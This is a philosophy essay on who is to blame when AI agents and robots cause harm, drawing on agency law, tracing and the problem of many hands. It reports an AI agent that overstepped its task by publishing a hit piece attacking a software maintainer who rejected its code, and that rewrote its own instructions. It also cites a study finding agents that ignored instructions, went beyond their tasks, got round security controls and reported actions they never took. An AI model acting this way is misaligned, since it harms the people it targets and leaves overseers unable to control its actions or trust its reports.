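Matthias himself describes a harm for which nobody is responsible and nobody needs to be. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, and his signals take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Society absorbs the cost through taxes or insurance, as it does with many accidents. If that is acceptable for a remotely controlled vehicle, we might wonder why it is not acceptable for the lift.

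Peter Königs accepts that robots may create responsibility gaps but denies that we should be very worried about them. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this position makes no sense, because a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved is like a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne has a point about the word "gap", which suggests that something ought to be there. Königs can avoid the objection by dropping the word. He could say that nobody is to blame for some of the harms robots do, and that this is no more troubling than the loss of the Mars vehicle. He would then accept step 4 of the argument above and deny premise 5.

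The Mars vehicle is an easy case because nobody was hurt. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps in harder cases. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. A doctor who has to choose may feel guilty for years, even if she chose well. The benefit of having a machine choose is that no doctor has to be the person who let one of them die.

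A responsibility gap is hard on the dead patient's family, who will want to know why he did not get the ventilator. Sparrow would say they are entitled to an answer, and the hospital can give one, because it decided to use the machine and approved the machine's rules. Perhaps we can have most of what Danaher wants without a gap. The hospital could tell the doctor that she is not to blame and still explain to the family how the decision was made.

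### Taking responsibility afterwards

Some philosophers think that although nobody may be responsible when the harm happens, somebody can become responsible later. David Enoch says that Williams's lorry driver, who blamelessly ran over a child, is not responsible immediately after the accident but can and ought to take responsibility for it. Kiener has extended the idea to autonomous weapons. Trystan Goetze similarly holds that people should take responsibility for harms closely connected to what they have made. A programmer whose software injured someone would not say it had nothing to do with him, just as a decent parent apologises for a window her son has broken.

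These proposals do not dispute premises 1 to 4, but try to prevent the gap from lasting. The main objection, which Kiener takes seriously, is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing by announcing it. If a stranger declared himself responsible for the accident to the dead child's parents, they would think he was mad. The driver's declaration makes sense only because he already has a special connection with the death. If so, we need to know what that connection is and whether it is already a kind of responsibility.

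### Kiener's two clauses

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2025) responds to the worry about a responsibility gap by arguing that AI creates an "abundance" of responsibility, because many people are answerable for the same harm. On his account, a person is answerable if she caused or contributed to the harm (the causation clause) and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type (the obligation clause). Neither clause requires fault. A lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own meets both, because he caused the harm and all drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people.

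Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. Suppose a father has a good reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't. His reason carries over as a reason to do the next best thing, which might be to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. Gardner thinks this is true even if the father was justified in not going.

A driver who has killed a child cannot undo it, so the next best thing is to avoid making it worse. If he shrugged and told the parents that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him, he would be treating their child's death with contempt, which would be a further harm. Kiener concludes that he owes them an answer if they ask for one. He should tell them what happened, what care he took, and that he takes the death seriously. Even if the police have already told them everything, they may want to hear it from him, and he still owes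 it to them.

The step from the father to the driver is a problem because the father did not do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver, by assumption, took every precaution he should have taken. Kiener admits this and relies instead on the mismatch between what the precautions were for and what happened. It might be simpler to say that the driver had two reasons, one to take care and another not to hit the child, and that he fully satisfied the first but not the second. Gardner's idea then applies to him directly.

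A sceptic could still say that the driver's duty to speak to the parents is a new one that arises from the accident, like a duty to call an ambulance. On this view, if the driver refuses, he is to blame for refusing, but that does not make him responsible for the death. Kiener does not claim to have a conclusive argument against this, but he thinks his account best explains why we expect so much more from the driver than from a witness to the same accident. On either view the driver owes the parents an answer, so the difference may not matter to them.

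### Too many people to ask

Kiener then replaces the lorry driver with Carol, who designed a driverless car's software, and Dan, who owns the car. The software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, its tyres slip and it crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Let us assume that neither Carol nor Dan was careless. Both contributed to the crash, and both had an obligation to guard against crashes, so each is answerable for the whole crash rather than half of it.

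According to Kiener, answerability does not come in degrees, though someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to reply. The testers, regulators, safety consultants and dashboard designers may also be answerable, but not everyone connected with the car is. If Carol had instead written a faulty backup system that would have crashed the car a moment later, but Dan's settings crashed it first, only Dan would have to answer for the crash, because the backup never did anything.

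This abundance creates a dilemma. A victim cannot in practice demand answers from everyone who contributed, since an injured passenger, for example, will not know most of their names. But if she picks out a few, her choice seems arbitrary and unjust to them. Many victims would reject the claim that it is unjust, because being asked for an explanation is a small burden compared with a crash. Kiener also allows that it may be right to approach the people with the greatest responsibility first, which would make the choice less arbitrary.

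He himself suggests returning to the idea of taking responsibility. If Carol steps forward, she gives the victim permission to hold her answerable, and nobody can complain that the choice was unfair. She was answerable all along, so she is not creating new responsibility. This repairs Enoch's proposal, but it depends on somebody stepping forward, and a company's lawyers may well advise its engineers not to.

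The abundance of responsibility that Kiener describes does not by itself refute the numbered argument, because the argument is about blame, and Carol and Dan are answerable but not blameworthy. Kiener responds that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. For example, nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but we don't think that anything is missing. If the people who contributed to a harm all gave proper answers for it, Kiener does not see why we would also need somebody to blame. He would still allow blame if their answers revealed a fault. So he can accept step 4 and deny premise 5.

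### Would an answer satisfy the victim?

Some victims mainly want reasons. A 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog compares an applicant turned down by a financial adviser with one turned down by a computer. The first can hold the adviser and the institution to account for a wrong decision, while the second may get no reasons, or a calculation that even specialists cannot explain. If someone at the institution had to answer for the refusal and could correct it, the second applicant would have little left to complain about.

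Parents whose child has died may want somebody to suffer for it. Oimann and Tollon describe an earlier paper in which Danaher used psychological evidence to argue that people are retributive by nature. He predicted that robots would leave them with nobody suitable to punish, and called this problem the "retribution gap". Steven Kraaijeveld replied that our retributive feelings are a poor guide to who deserves blame. That seems right. However much we sympathise with the parents, they have no claim to see a blameless driver punished.

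An answer can also fail to satisfy someone who doesn't want revenge. The lorry driver can truthfully say that he never chose to hit the child. But in Sparrow's example, the aircraft selected the soldiers it killed, and there may be no human being who can tell a widow why it killed her husband. She might receive thirty letters from engineers and officers, each truthfully saying that the writer was careful and is very sorry, and feel worse after reading them.

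She needs access to the records and somebody independent to ask the questions, so that she can test the answers. At the start she does not know whether anyone was careless. Kiener's approach works best here because it lets her demand an explanation before she has proved any fault, and blame may follow from what she learns. If the inquiry finds that everyone behaved well, she has still received the explanation she was owed, though she may have wanted a different result.

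### Orders in ordinary language

Matthias wrote about lifts and Sparrow about bombers, and neither machine took instructions the way a human assistant does. A landlord can tell an AI agent in plain English to get a flat empty by June, to offer the tenant up to £2,000, never to pretend to be a court and to check with him if she refuses. He can also correct it halfway through. The commander in Sparrow's case had much cruder choices. One of Sparrow's real examples is LOCAAS, a flying munition that the US Air Force was developing. It was designed to search 33 square miles, pick out a target and select one of three warhead settings, but nobody could have discussed with it which vehicles to spare.

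So the landlord has more control over what he asks for, but he may not have more control over what happens. His instructions rule out only the tricks he has thought of, and the model may not follow them reliably, especially after reading fifty emails that push it toward doing something else. The commander could also foresee the kind of harm he risked, which was an explosion somewhere in those 33 square miles. Software with access to the landlord's email, files and bank account could harm the tenant, his other tenants or the landlord himself in ways that have little to do with the flat.

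Matthias argues that an operator gains control of a machine by learning from its manual what it will do. But no manual could list what an AI agent will do when the landlord types "Get the flat empty by June". By Matthias's rule, the landlord therefore never receives full control, and the developer does not keep it either. A fluent reply can make the landlord think he has more control than he does, because it suggests that the software has understood the limits he left unstated.

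The landlord could ask to approve each step, but approval can be a mere formality. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that two nearby warships had identified the airliner correctly, but their captains did not challenge the cruiser because they thought its automated defence system gave its crew better information than they had. Sparrow has a similar worry about pilots who rely on what an AI system shows them when deciding whether to fire. A landlord who hurriedly approves forty letters is hardly in a better position than those pilots.

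However, the landlord has advantages over a military commander that have nothing to do with language. Sparrow expected armies to remove human supervision because air combat would become too fast for people and the enemy could jam their communications. The landlord doesn't face jamming, and his letters can wait a day, so he has time to read them slowly. He can also refuse the software access to his headed paper or his bank account, and those limits hold however it interprets his instructions. Himmelreich's claim that a person can control the risk without controlling the action therefore fits the landlord better than a commander in battle.

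An article on AIhub warns that autonomous systems can act faster than people can intervene, which is a good reason to set their permissions beforehand. With most AI agents, then, premise 2 will be true of the particular act but false of the risk. The landlord did not foresee a forged court notice, but he could have foreseen that software pushed to empty a flat might send something dishonest, and he could have stopped it from sending anything.

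There will be exceptions. Imagine that he read every letter, gave the software no access to anything else and used a product that its makers had tested thoroughly. The software then reached the tenant through a fault in the email system that nobody had reason to suspect. He would owe her an explanation, as the lorry driver owes one to the parents, and so might the people who built the software. If a proper inquiry confirmed their explanations, nobody would be to blame for the serious harm she had suffered, and the decent thing would be to find her somewhere to live.

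## What does a person answer for after giving a vague instruction?

Few people who hand work to software are as careful as that landlord. Suppose Ruth, who works at a small radio station, types "Free up some space on the shared drive" to an AI agent and goes home. Overnight it deletes forty hours of interviews that her colleague Gareth had recorded for a documentary and kept nowhere else. Her instruction was vague, in that it left open which methods, limits or results she would accept. She can still be to blame for the deletion even if she did not authorise it.

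### What a few words authorise

No employer spells out everything, so lawyers have had to decide how much a short instruction authorizes. Express authority covers what the principal asks for in words, and implied authority covers what she did not mention but the executor can reasonably take her to want. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which summarizes case law and is not a statute. Under section 2.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an executor has authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to act as he does. Section 2.02 adds acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as he reasonably understands them.

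A driver who has to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), part of a free law textbook, gives a harder example. Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller is Paul's enemy from school, and he adds a clause that would send any claim about the seller's old bullying of Paul to private arbitration instead of a court. Adam has authority to sign an ordinary contract for the books but not this one, because no reasonable person would think that Paul, in asking for books, also wanted to give up his right to a trial about something else.

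If the executor knows what the principal means by her words, the instruction has that meaning, however odd it is. Otherwise, it means what a reasonable person in his position would understand by it in the circumstances. So an engineer who knows from experience that Ruth only ever means temporary files may delete only those. A new engineer could probably also delete duplicates and old backups. Neither could delete the only copy of a colleague's interviews, and by this test Ruth did not authorise the software to do it.

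### When the executor reads the words differently

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so software cannot be an agent in that sense. A court could still fairly decide what Ruth authorised by considering what a reasonable person would have understood in the software's place. But a human engineer can ask himself the same question before he deletes anything, and he can ring Ruth if he is unsure. The limit on his authority is therefore a fairly good guide to what he will do, whereas a limit on the software's authority may be no guide at all to what it will do.

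Ruth's software, like the professor's, lacks the knowledge a colleague would have picked up at work. It has a list of file names, sizes and dates, and the interviews may look like a large folder that nobody has opened since March.

The software's interpretation of Ruth's instruction also comes largely from other people. Open Casebook describes an assistant who buys his boss a coffee because of a magazine article. He probably has no authority to do so, since nothing she said or did led him to think she wanted one. Similarly, an AI model has learned what people tend to mean by "free up some space" mostly from text unrelated to Ruth. Relying on the ordinary meanings of words is not a fault in itself, and a new engineer would do it too, but he would know he was guessing about a stranger's wishes and might check. Developers train models to fill such gaps sensibly, with mixed results.

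The unstated limit still gives Gareth grounds to complain that nobody had authority to delete his work, but it did not protect his files.

### Grades of fault

How much Ruth is to blame depends on what she wanted, what she knew and what she should have known. If any of these were different, her blame could change even though the instruction and the deletion stayed the same.

Ruth is most to blame if she intends the harm. In this case, she wants to ruin Gareth's documentary, and she knows that the software removes the largest old files first and that his are the largest. She words the instruction vaguely only to hide her intent, and she is as much to blame as if she had deleted the interviews by hand.

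A reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk of causing harm, without aiming at it. Suppose the software has twice deleted files that people needed. Ruth remembers this, thinks it might happen again, and goes ahead because she wants to catch her train.

Wilful ignorance is avoiding a fact on purpose. Suppose the software offers to show Ruth a list of what it is about to delete. She suspects Gareth's interviews are on it, and she declines to look so that she can say afterwards she did not know. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the United States Supreme Court set two conditions for treating such a person as if she had known. She must believe the fact is very probably true, and she must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

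Choosing not to know something is not always wrong. A defence lawyer may have good reason not to ask her client whether he did it. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, an executor who wants a principal's consent to something that would otherwise be disloyal to her must normally disclose the relevant facts first, but not those she has made clear she does not wish to hear. That is reasonable because the interests at stake are her own and she can give them up. But Ruth cannot give up Gareth's interest in his interviews by declining to read a list.

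A negligent person does not notice a risk that she should have noticed. Perhaps Ruth never considers that people keep their only copies on the shared drive, although anybody who had worked there for a month would have thought of it. Negligence is usually less bad than recklessness, but the difference depends on what she was thinking at the time, which she may not remember accurately.

Finally, she may have made a blameless mistake. In this case, she gave the software access only to her own folder, tested it on copies and read the list. But the storage system had filed Gareth's interviews in her folder under the names of her old drafts, because of a fault that nobody had reason to suspect. She still owes him an explanation, for the reasons Kiener gives, but he has no reason to blame her.

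### Going back to an earlier choice

Ruth was asleep when the software deleted the interviews, so she had no control over it at that moment. In a way, a driver too drunk to brake in time has no control either, but we blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing. We do the same when we trace John's ignorance about the treadmill button back to his throwing away the booklet.

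With software, the earlier choice is often about access or review. Ruth may have given the agent permission in January to delete anything on the drive, because ticking one box was quicker than choosing folders, or she may have turned off its confirmation step in March. If either choice was careless, she can be to blame for what happened in June. But tracing blame back to that choice cannot make her fault worse than it was when she made it. If she was only negligent in ticking the box, she did not destroy the interviews recklessly, however much they mattered.

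Manuel Vargas argued in 2005 that tracing often leads back to a time when nobody could have foreseen the harm. In his example, a teenager called Jeff makes himself into a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular. Many years later he lays off some employees cruelly without noticing that he is being cruel. At fifteen he could not have predicted anything about those employees. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that he did not need to predict that, because he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly.

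Their reply seems right, and it applies well to software. In January Ruth could not have predicted that she would lose Gareth's interviews in June, but she could have predicted that software with permission to delete everything might delete something that mattered. The reply would not cover a wholly different kind of harm, such as the software using the drive to send abuse to listeners.

### One risk taken two hundred times

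A standing instruction runs again and again, which changes the size of the risk. Suppose that on any given night there is a 2% chance that the software deletes something important, and that each night is independent of the others. The chance that a single night goes well is 0.98. The chance that 200 nights all go well is 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.018. So the chance of at least one harmful deletion is

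1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.982, or about 98%.

The chance passes 50% on the 35th night, and over all 200 nights Ruth should expect about four harmful deletions. A check that caught nine in ten of them would cut the nightly risk to 0.2%, but would still leave a 33% chance of at least one getting through over the 200 nights. To reduce the risk for the whole period to 2%, she would need software that went wrong about once in ten thousand nights.

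Real runs are often not independent. If the software goes wrong whenever it meets a certain kind of folder, it may do no harm for months and then a lot of harm in one week. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that the set-up is faulty and goes wrong every night, and a 98% chance that it never does. The expected number of harmful deletions is still four.

Ruth can call it bad luck if she uses the software once and loses the interviews, but not if she leaves it running every night for most of a year and losses follow, even though she could not have predicted which night they would start. Knowing that harm will eventually happen does not by itself make her blameworthy, since a careful bus company knows that its buses will eventually kill somebody and still has good reason to run them. But Ruth takes the risk only to free some disk space, which she could have done by spending a few minutes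 on a list. If Gareth complains, she will also learn about the first loss, and it would be reckless to carry on as before.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The best-documented public case of a vague instruction going wrong is the one Schiavi used to illustrate responsibility laundering. In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh wrote in his first post, quoted in jmason (2026), *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the library's maintainers were receiving so much poor machine-written code that they had begun to require a human who could show that they understood each change.

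The agent's code replaced one function with a faster one. Shambaugh closed the request because he had set the task aside for beginners. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that writing up the task took him longer than doing it himself would have, and that he did it to give new programmers something to learn from. He and the other maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code no matter who had written it.

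The agent then searched Shambaugh's record of contributions, published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and gatekeeping, and linked to it under the closed request. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log that appeared on the agent's website, describes the post and the link under the heading "Counterattack". It contrasts the 36% improvement in speed that the agent had measured with a 25% improvement of Shambaugh's that the project had accepted, and lists "Research is weaponizable" as a lesson. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog rather than his.

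Nobody claimed the agent at first. Shambaugh showed from its public activity that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. Somebody had anonymously come forward as the agent's operator by 20 February, when *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) linked to Shambaugh's fourth post about the affair. The operator would be both principal and deployer. The AI Incident Database lists the case as number 1373, with the deployer unknown.

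The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in open-source projects, submit the fixes, and keep a blog so the operator could follow its work without getting messages. The operator claims to have given it very little guidance, usually replying "you respond, dont ask me" when it reported a comment from a maintainer. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and claims to have replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the angry reaction. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator has not explained why.

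Shambaugh reprints the file that defined the agent's character. A line near the top reads "Your a scientific programming God!" The agent's instructions were to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The file also set some limits, including "Charm over cruelty" and a rule against being an asshole or leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game". It contained no instruction to attack anybody and none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get round a model's safety training. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator does not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added or changed.

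Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that there was no agent and a person wrote the post. These are the victim's own estimates, but he gives reasons on each side. The agent worked too fast for a human, its posts read like machine writing, and it later apologised. Against that, the operator is anonymous and nobody else has the full records. Scepticism is reasonable, since 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes that much of the supposed machine activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was clearly human.

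### How much was the operator at fault?

The operator made several separate decisions, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Decision | Evidence | Fault, if the evidence is right |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent publish without approval | The operator's word, though the public activity fits it | Recklessness, or at least negligence |
| Wrote the combative file or let the agent rewrite it | The operator's copy, and a less complete one on the agent's blog | Negligence |
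| Told the agent to reply without asking | The operator's word alone | Negligence, or wilful ignorance if the operator expected trouble |
| Neither ordered nor read the attack | The operator's word, with some support from the activity record | None beyond the rows above, but intention if the claim is false |
| Left the agent running for six days | The public record, plus the operator's admission of having heard about the reaction | Recklessness at least |

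The set-up looks worse than careless because the operator had thought about what the agent might do wrong but had taken precautions only to protect themselves. The operator volunteered that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, to keep the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent was doing, which made it less likely that any of them would notice a problem.

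The two copies of the file agree on nearly everything, but this is weaker support than it seems, since the operator could post to the agent's blog. If the operator wrote the aggressive lines, a quarrel with a maintainer was quite predictable. If the agent added them, the operator's fault was letting it rewrite its own instructions unwatched. The file required the agent to tell the user about any change, so the operator may have ignored warnings.

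"You respond, dont ask me" comes close to wilful ignorance, because the operator was turning down a chance to look. But someone who says this out of boredom is not deliberately avoiding a fact they believe is probably true. We also do not know whether the agent mentioned Shambaugh's refusal before it attacked him. Negligence is therefore the fairer charge on the present evidence.

The operator's clearest fault was failing to act after learning that people were angry about the post. Reading it would have taken five minutes, yet the post, which named a real person, stayed up, and the agent went on submitting code to other projects. A boss who corrects an employee only after the event is more responsible than one who urges restraint beforehand, because the boss who kept quiet had the same chance to prevent the harm and did not use it. The agent claimed the opposite in a comment of its own. In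 *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) distinguishes the authority that a principal grants an AI agent from an owner's power to shut it down. The operator had both and could have used either on the first day.

The operator's apology was also inadequate. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize", which leaves open whether there was any harm. A reporter at the news site Ars Technica behaved better. He had used AI while writing about the affair and published quotations that Shambaugh had never written, but he apologised under his own name and took responsibility, so readers knew whom to blame.

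If the operator is lying and ordered the attack, none of these gradations matter much, because the operator deliberately used a machine to smear a stranger. By Shambaugh's odds, the chance that some human did this on purpose is about one in four.

### What users report

Whether a user is negligent depends partly on what she should expect, and we can't infer what an ordinary user should expect from one unusual case. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for what they call delegation failures, in which an AI agent carries out a task in a way the user didn't expect, and excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable enough. After reading an initial sample by hand, they used a language model to search for further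 types of failure and then to sort the posts. They identified 23 types and found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts.

The most common problem was that the agent kept running without making progress, with 1,017 instances. The agent ignored an explicit instruction in 863 instances, departed from the expected course or an agreed plan in 763, and reported actions it had not taken in 679. It went beyond the task in 498 and took a serious step without asking in 276.

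Only 2.7% of the posts described a failure, but that is not a failure rate for AI agents. The counts are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. People post about what annoys them and seldom mention tasks that go well, and a single post might follow one task or a thousand. In tests, the sorting program also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each read five short scenarios and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Fifteen of the 17 people who rated excessive agreement with the user had experienced it. Among those who rated other failures, only five of 17 had known an agent to get round a security control, and one of 14 had known one to expose private information. The failures people thought most serious were generally the ones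 they thought hardest to notice. Only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure before they saw the scenarios. These figures are rough, because most respondents were software engineers or researchers and each type of failure had at most 17 raters.

Given the study's findings, anyone who uses these systems regularly now has reason to know that they sometimes exceed their instructions, so "it never occurred to me" is a poor excuse for someone like Rathbun's operator. But if the worst failures are hard to spot, it may be unfair to blame a user for missing one while the agent was working. If the user is at fault, it is more likely for giving the agent too much access beforehand.

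More careful wording would not have prevented all of this. In about a quarter of the instances, the agent ignored an explicit instruction or departed from the expected course, and in many of these the user had already been clear. People in the survey still proposed changing the instructions more often than any other remedy. Models seem to be getting better at following instructions, since failures to stick to instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of the reports over the 18 months.

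### Would a duty to check defeat the point?

People delegate to save time and attention. If Ruth had to list every file the software could touch and inspect each deletion, she might as well clear the drive herself. One Reddit user, whom Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, complained of having to "babysit" an agent until the work took "several times longer than just doing it myself". A duty to specify and check everything would make nearly all delegation pointless, including delegation to people.

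Nobody has such a duty. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and what is reasonable depends partly on how burdensome the care is. In 1947, to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave the barge with nobody aboard, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose that reading the list would take Ruth two minutes, that there is a 2% chance of losing Gareth's interviews, and that recording them again would take him 100 hours. The expected loss is 2% of 100 hours, or two hours, so she should read the list. If she risked losing only a file that anyone could replace in five minutes, the expected loss would be six seconds and she could reasonably skip it.

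In this sum, Ruth's time and Gareth's are interchangeable, but she saves the two minutes and he would lose the 100 hours without having agreed to the risk. Some of the people he interviewed may also have died since. Both points suggest she should take more care than the sum alone would justify. The same applies to Rathbun's operator, whose experiment saved one person the trouble of supervising it but used up the time of volunteers who had asked for human contributors.

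The objection is strongest against constant approval, because people soon start clicking "yes" automatically. A person can instead set a few limits once and let the software work within them. The operator could have let the agent write code freely but held back any blog post that named somebody. Mittal and colleagues suggest that software could preview a whole risky task before starting it, and afterwards show evidence of what it did, such as screenshots, so that users need not rely on its own report. They have not tested whether this would reduce the harm.

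A user can also check less as she gains experience, as an employer does with a new assistant, but only if the executor stays much the same. The operator kept switching models, so a week without problems with one was weak evidence about the next. Ruth should be wary after a major update for the same reason.

Sometimes reasonable care will take more effort than the task is worth, and then the person delegating it should do it herself or leave it undone. That will not happen very often, because many precautions take little effort. If Ruth had set the shared drive to keep deleted files for thirty days, which takes about a minute, Gareth could have had his interviews back before lunch.

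## How is responsibility shared among the user, the deployer and the developer?

Ruth may not have had control over the setting that would have saved Gareth's interviews. Suppose an IT company, the deployer, installed the AI agent at the radio station, let it delete anything on the shared drive, and turned off the thirty-day bin to save on storage. Another company, the developer, trained the model inside the agent in a way that made it more likely to respond to "Free up some space" by running a command than by asking a question. Gareth would still have his interviews if Ruth had read the list of files, if the IT company had left the bin on, or if the developer had trained the model to ask.

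### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computing in 1996, using the Therac-25 as one of her examples.

Sometimes the only problem is that outsiders cannot find out who did what. Gareth does not know which company turned off the bin, and he could find out from good records. But the records might show only three small lapses, none of which would have caused him any loss without the other two. Each party can then point to the others. That is a poor excuse, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among them, and Ruth was just as careless whether or not the others were.

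The amount of care that is reasonable for one party can still depend on what the others do, because people may rely on one another's precautions. Suppose three independent checks stand between a request and a lost file, and each misses one dangerous deletion in ten. All three fail together once in a thousand times. If everyone relaxes because they trust the other two, and each check now misses half, all three fail one time in eight, 125 times as often. So it matters whether the trust was justified. Ruth could reasonably assume that a professional IT company kept backups, but it was not reasonable for the company to assume that a radio producer would read a list of file names every evening.

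### The nearest human

In practice, people may not look for everyone who contributed to a failure. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the human closest to it, even if that person had little control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because in Elish's cases a person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

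One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. They then cut back the emergency cooling. The operators received much of the blame, although they had acted on a misleading display that somebody else had designed.

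The person closest to a machine can share the blame for the harm it causes. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez deserved blame, but she was not the only one who did. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and found that it had not designed the software to allow for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

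A few famous accidents cannot establish how often this happens. Experiments can test whether onlookers generally blame in this way and whether naming the developer changes their minds. But Elish's argument is already a good reason to be suspicious of confirmation prompts, a common safeguard. If the IT company adds a "Confirm?" button that shows Ruth four thousand file names and no warning, she gains very little control, and the company has a clear record that she approved the deletion.

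### What each party controls

The fairest place to start is with what each party could have done differently.

| Party | Controls | Does not control | What its fault depends on in Gareth's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (Ruth) | The request, and whether she looks at the list | How the model interprets her words | Whether she had reason to expect a dangerous deletion |
| Deployer (the IT company) | Access, standing instructions, confirmation steps and backups | What users type, and how the developer trained the model | Whether the agent needed so much access, and why the bin was off |
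| Developer | Training, testing, and warnings about known faults | Which files are on the drive and who has copies | Whether it trained and tested the model to check before deleting |

One party can fill several of these roles, as Rathbun's operator did.

The developer determines how the model tends to interpret unclear requests, but never sees Ruth's. Its staff decide which outputs they want, and training makes outputs of that kind more likely, though not certain. If the model misreads one clean-up request in ten thousand, Ruth may never have a problem, but a developer whose model receives a million such requests a day should expect a hundred misreadings daily. The developer can't claim to be surprised by any of them, though it may still have good reason to offer the product.

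### How developers have written the choice down

The developers Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and released a rewritten version for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and revised it several times in 2025, adding a passage that September on how far an AI agent may act without supervision. The documents use different terms for the deployer, which can confuse readers who compare them. Anthropic uses "operator", while OpenAI uses "developer", meaning someone who builds a product on OpenAI's model.

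Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what someone instructed it to do. It compares a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative with one who does so on the client's instructions. Both may have acted wrongly, but the first is more culpable. It is doubtful that Claude can be culpable at all, so the comparison works better as a design rule that the model should be more cautious about steps nobody requested. OpenAI's Model Spec sorts risks by whether a person gives a harmful instruction, the model pursues the wrong goal, or the model makes an error in carrying out the right one. Its example of a wrong goal, which is almost the same as Ruth's case, is a user who asks the assistant to clean up his desktop and loses all his files.

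Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree on how models should handle unclear requests. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret people neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider their deeper aims and the standards they would not think to mention. Somebody who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but need not fix them. If a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask for clarification. OpenAI also tells its models to look past the literal wording, and to weigh the consequences of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of interrupting the user. A model that behaved as either company intends would probably have checked with Ruth. Anthropic says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

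Anthropic and OpenAI differ more on how a model should know its limits. Anthropic asks Claude to stay within what people have requested and authorised, and to avoid high-stakes actions that they have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. This is like asking what the landlord would have said if his assistant had told him about the forgery in advance. OpenAI puts more weight on an agreed scope, which covers the smaller goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause (such as spending money, disclosing data or changing files) and when it should stop and consult. Anthropic's test depends on the model guessing well what Ruth would forbid. OpenAI's is safer when people use it properly, but Ruth was on her way home and delegated the job to avoid discussing such details.

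### Is the developer a part-author of the deed?

The developer might seem to have written part of Ruth's instruction, since she typed only a few words and the developer had already decided what words like those would normally lead to. If a manager gave his staff a code book in which "free up some space" meant "delete the largest old folders", we would say he had helped decide what they deleted.

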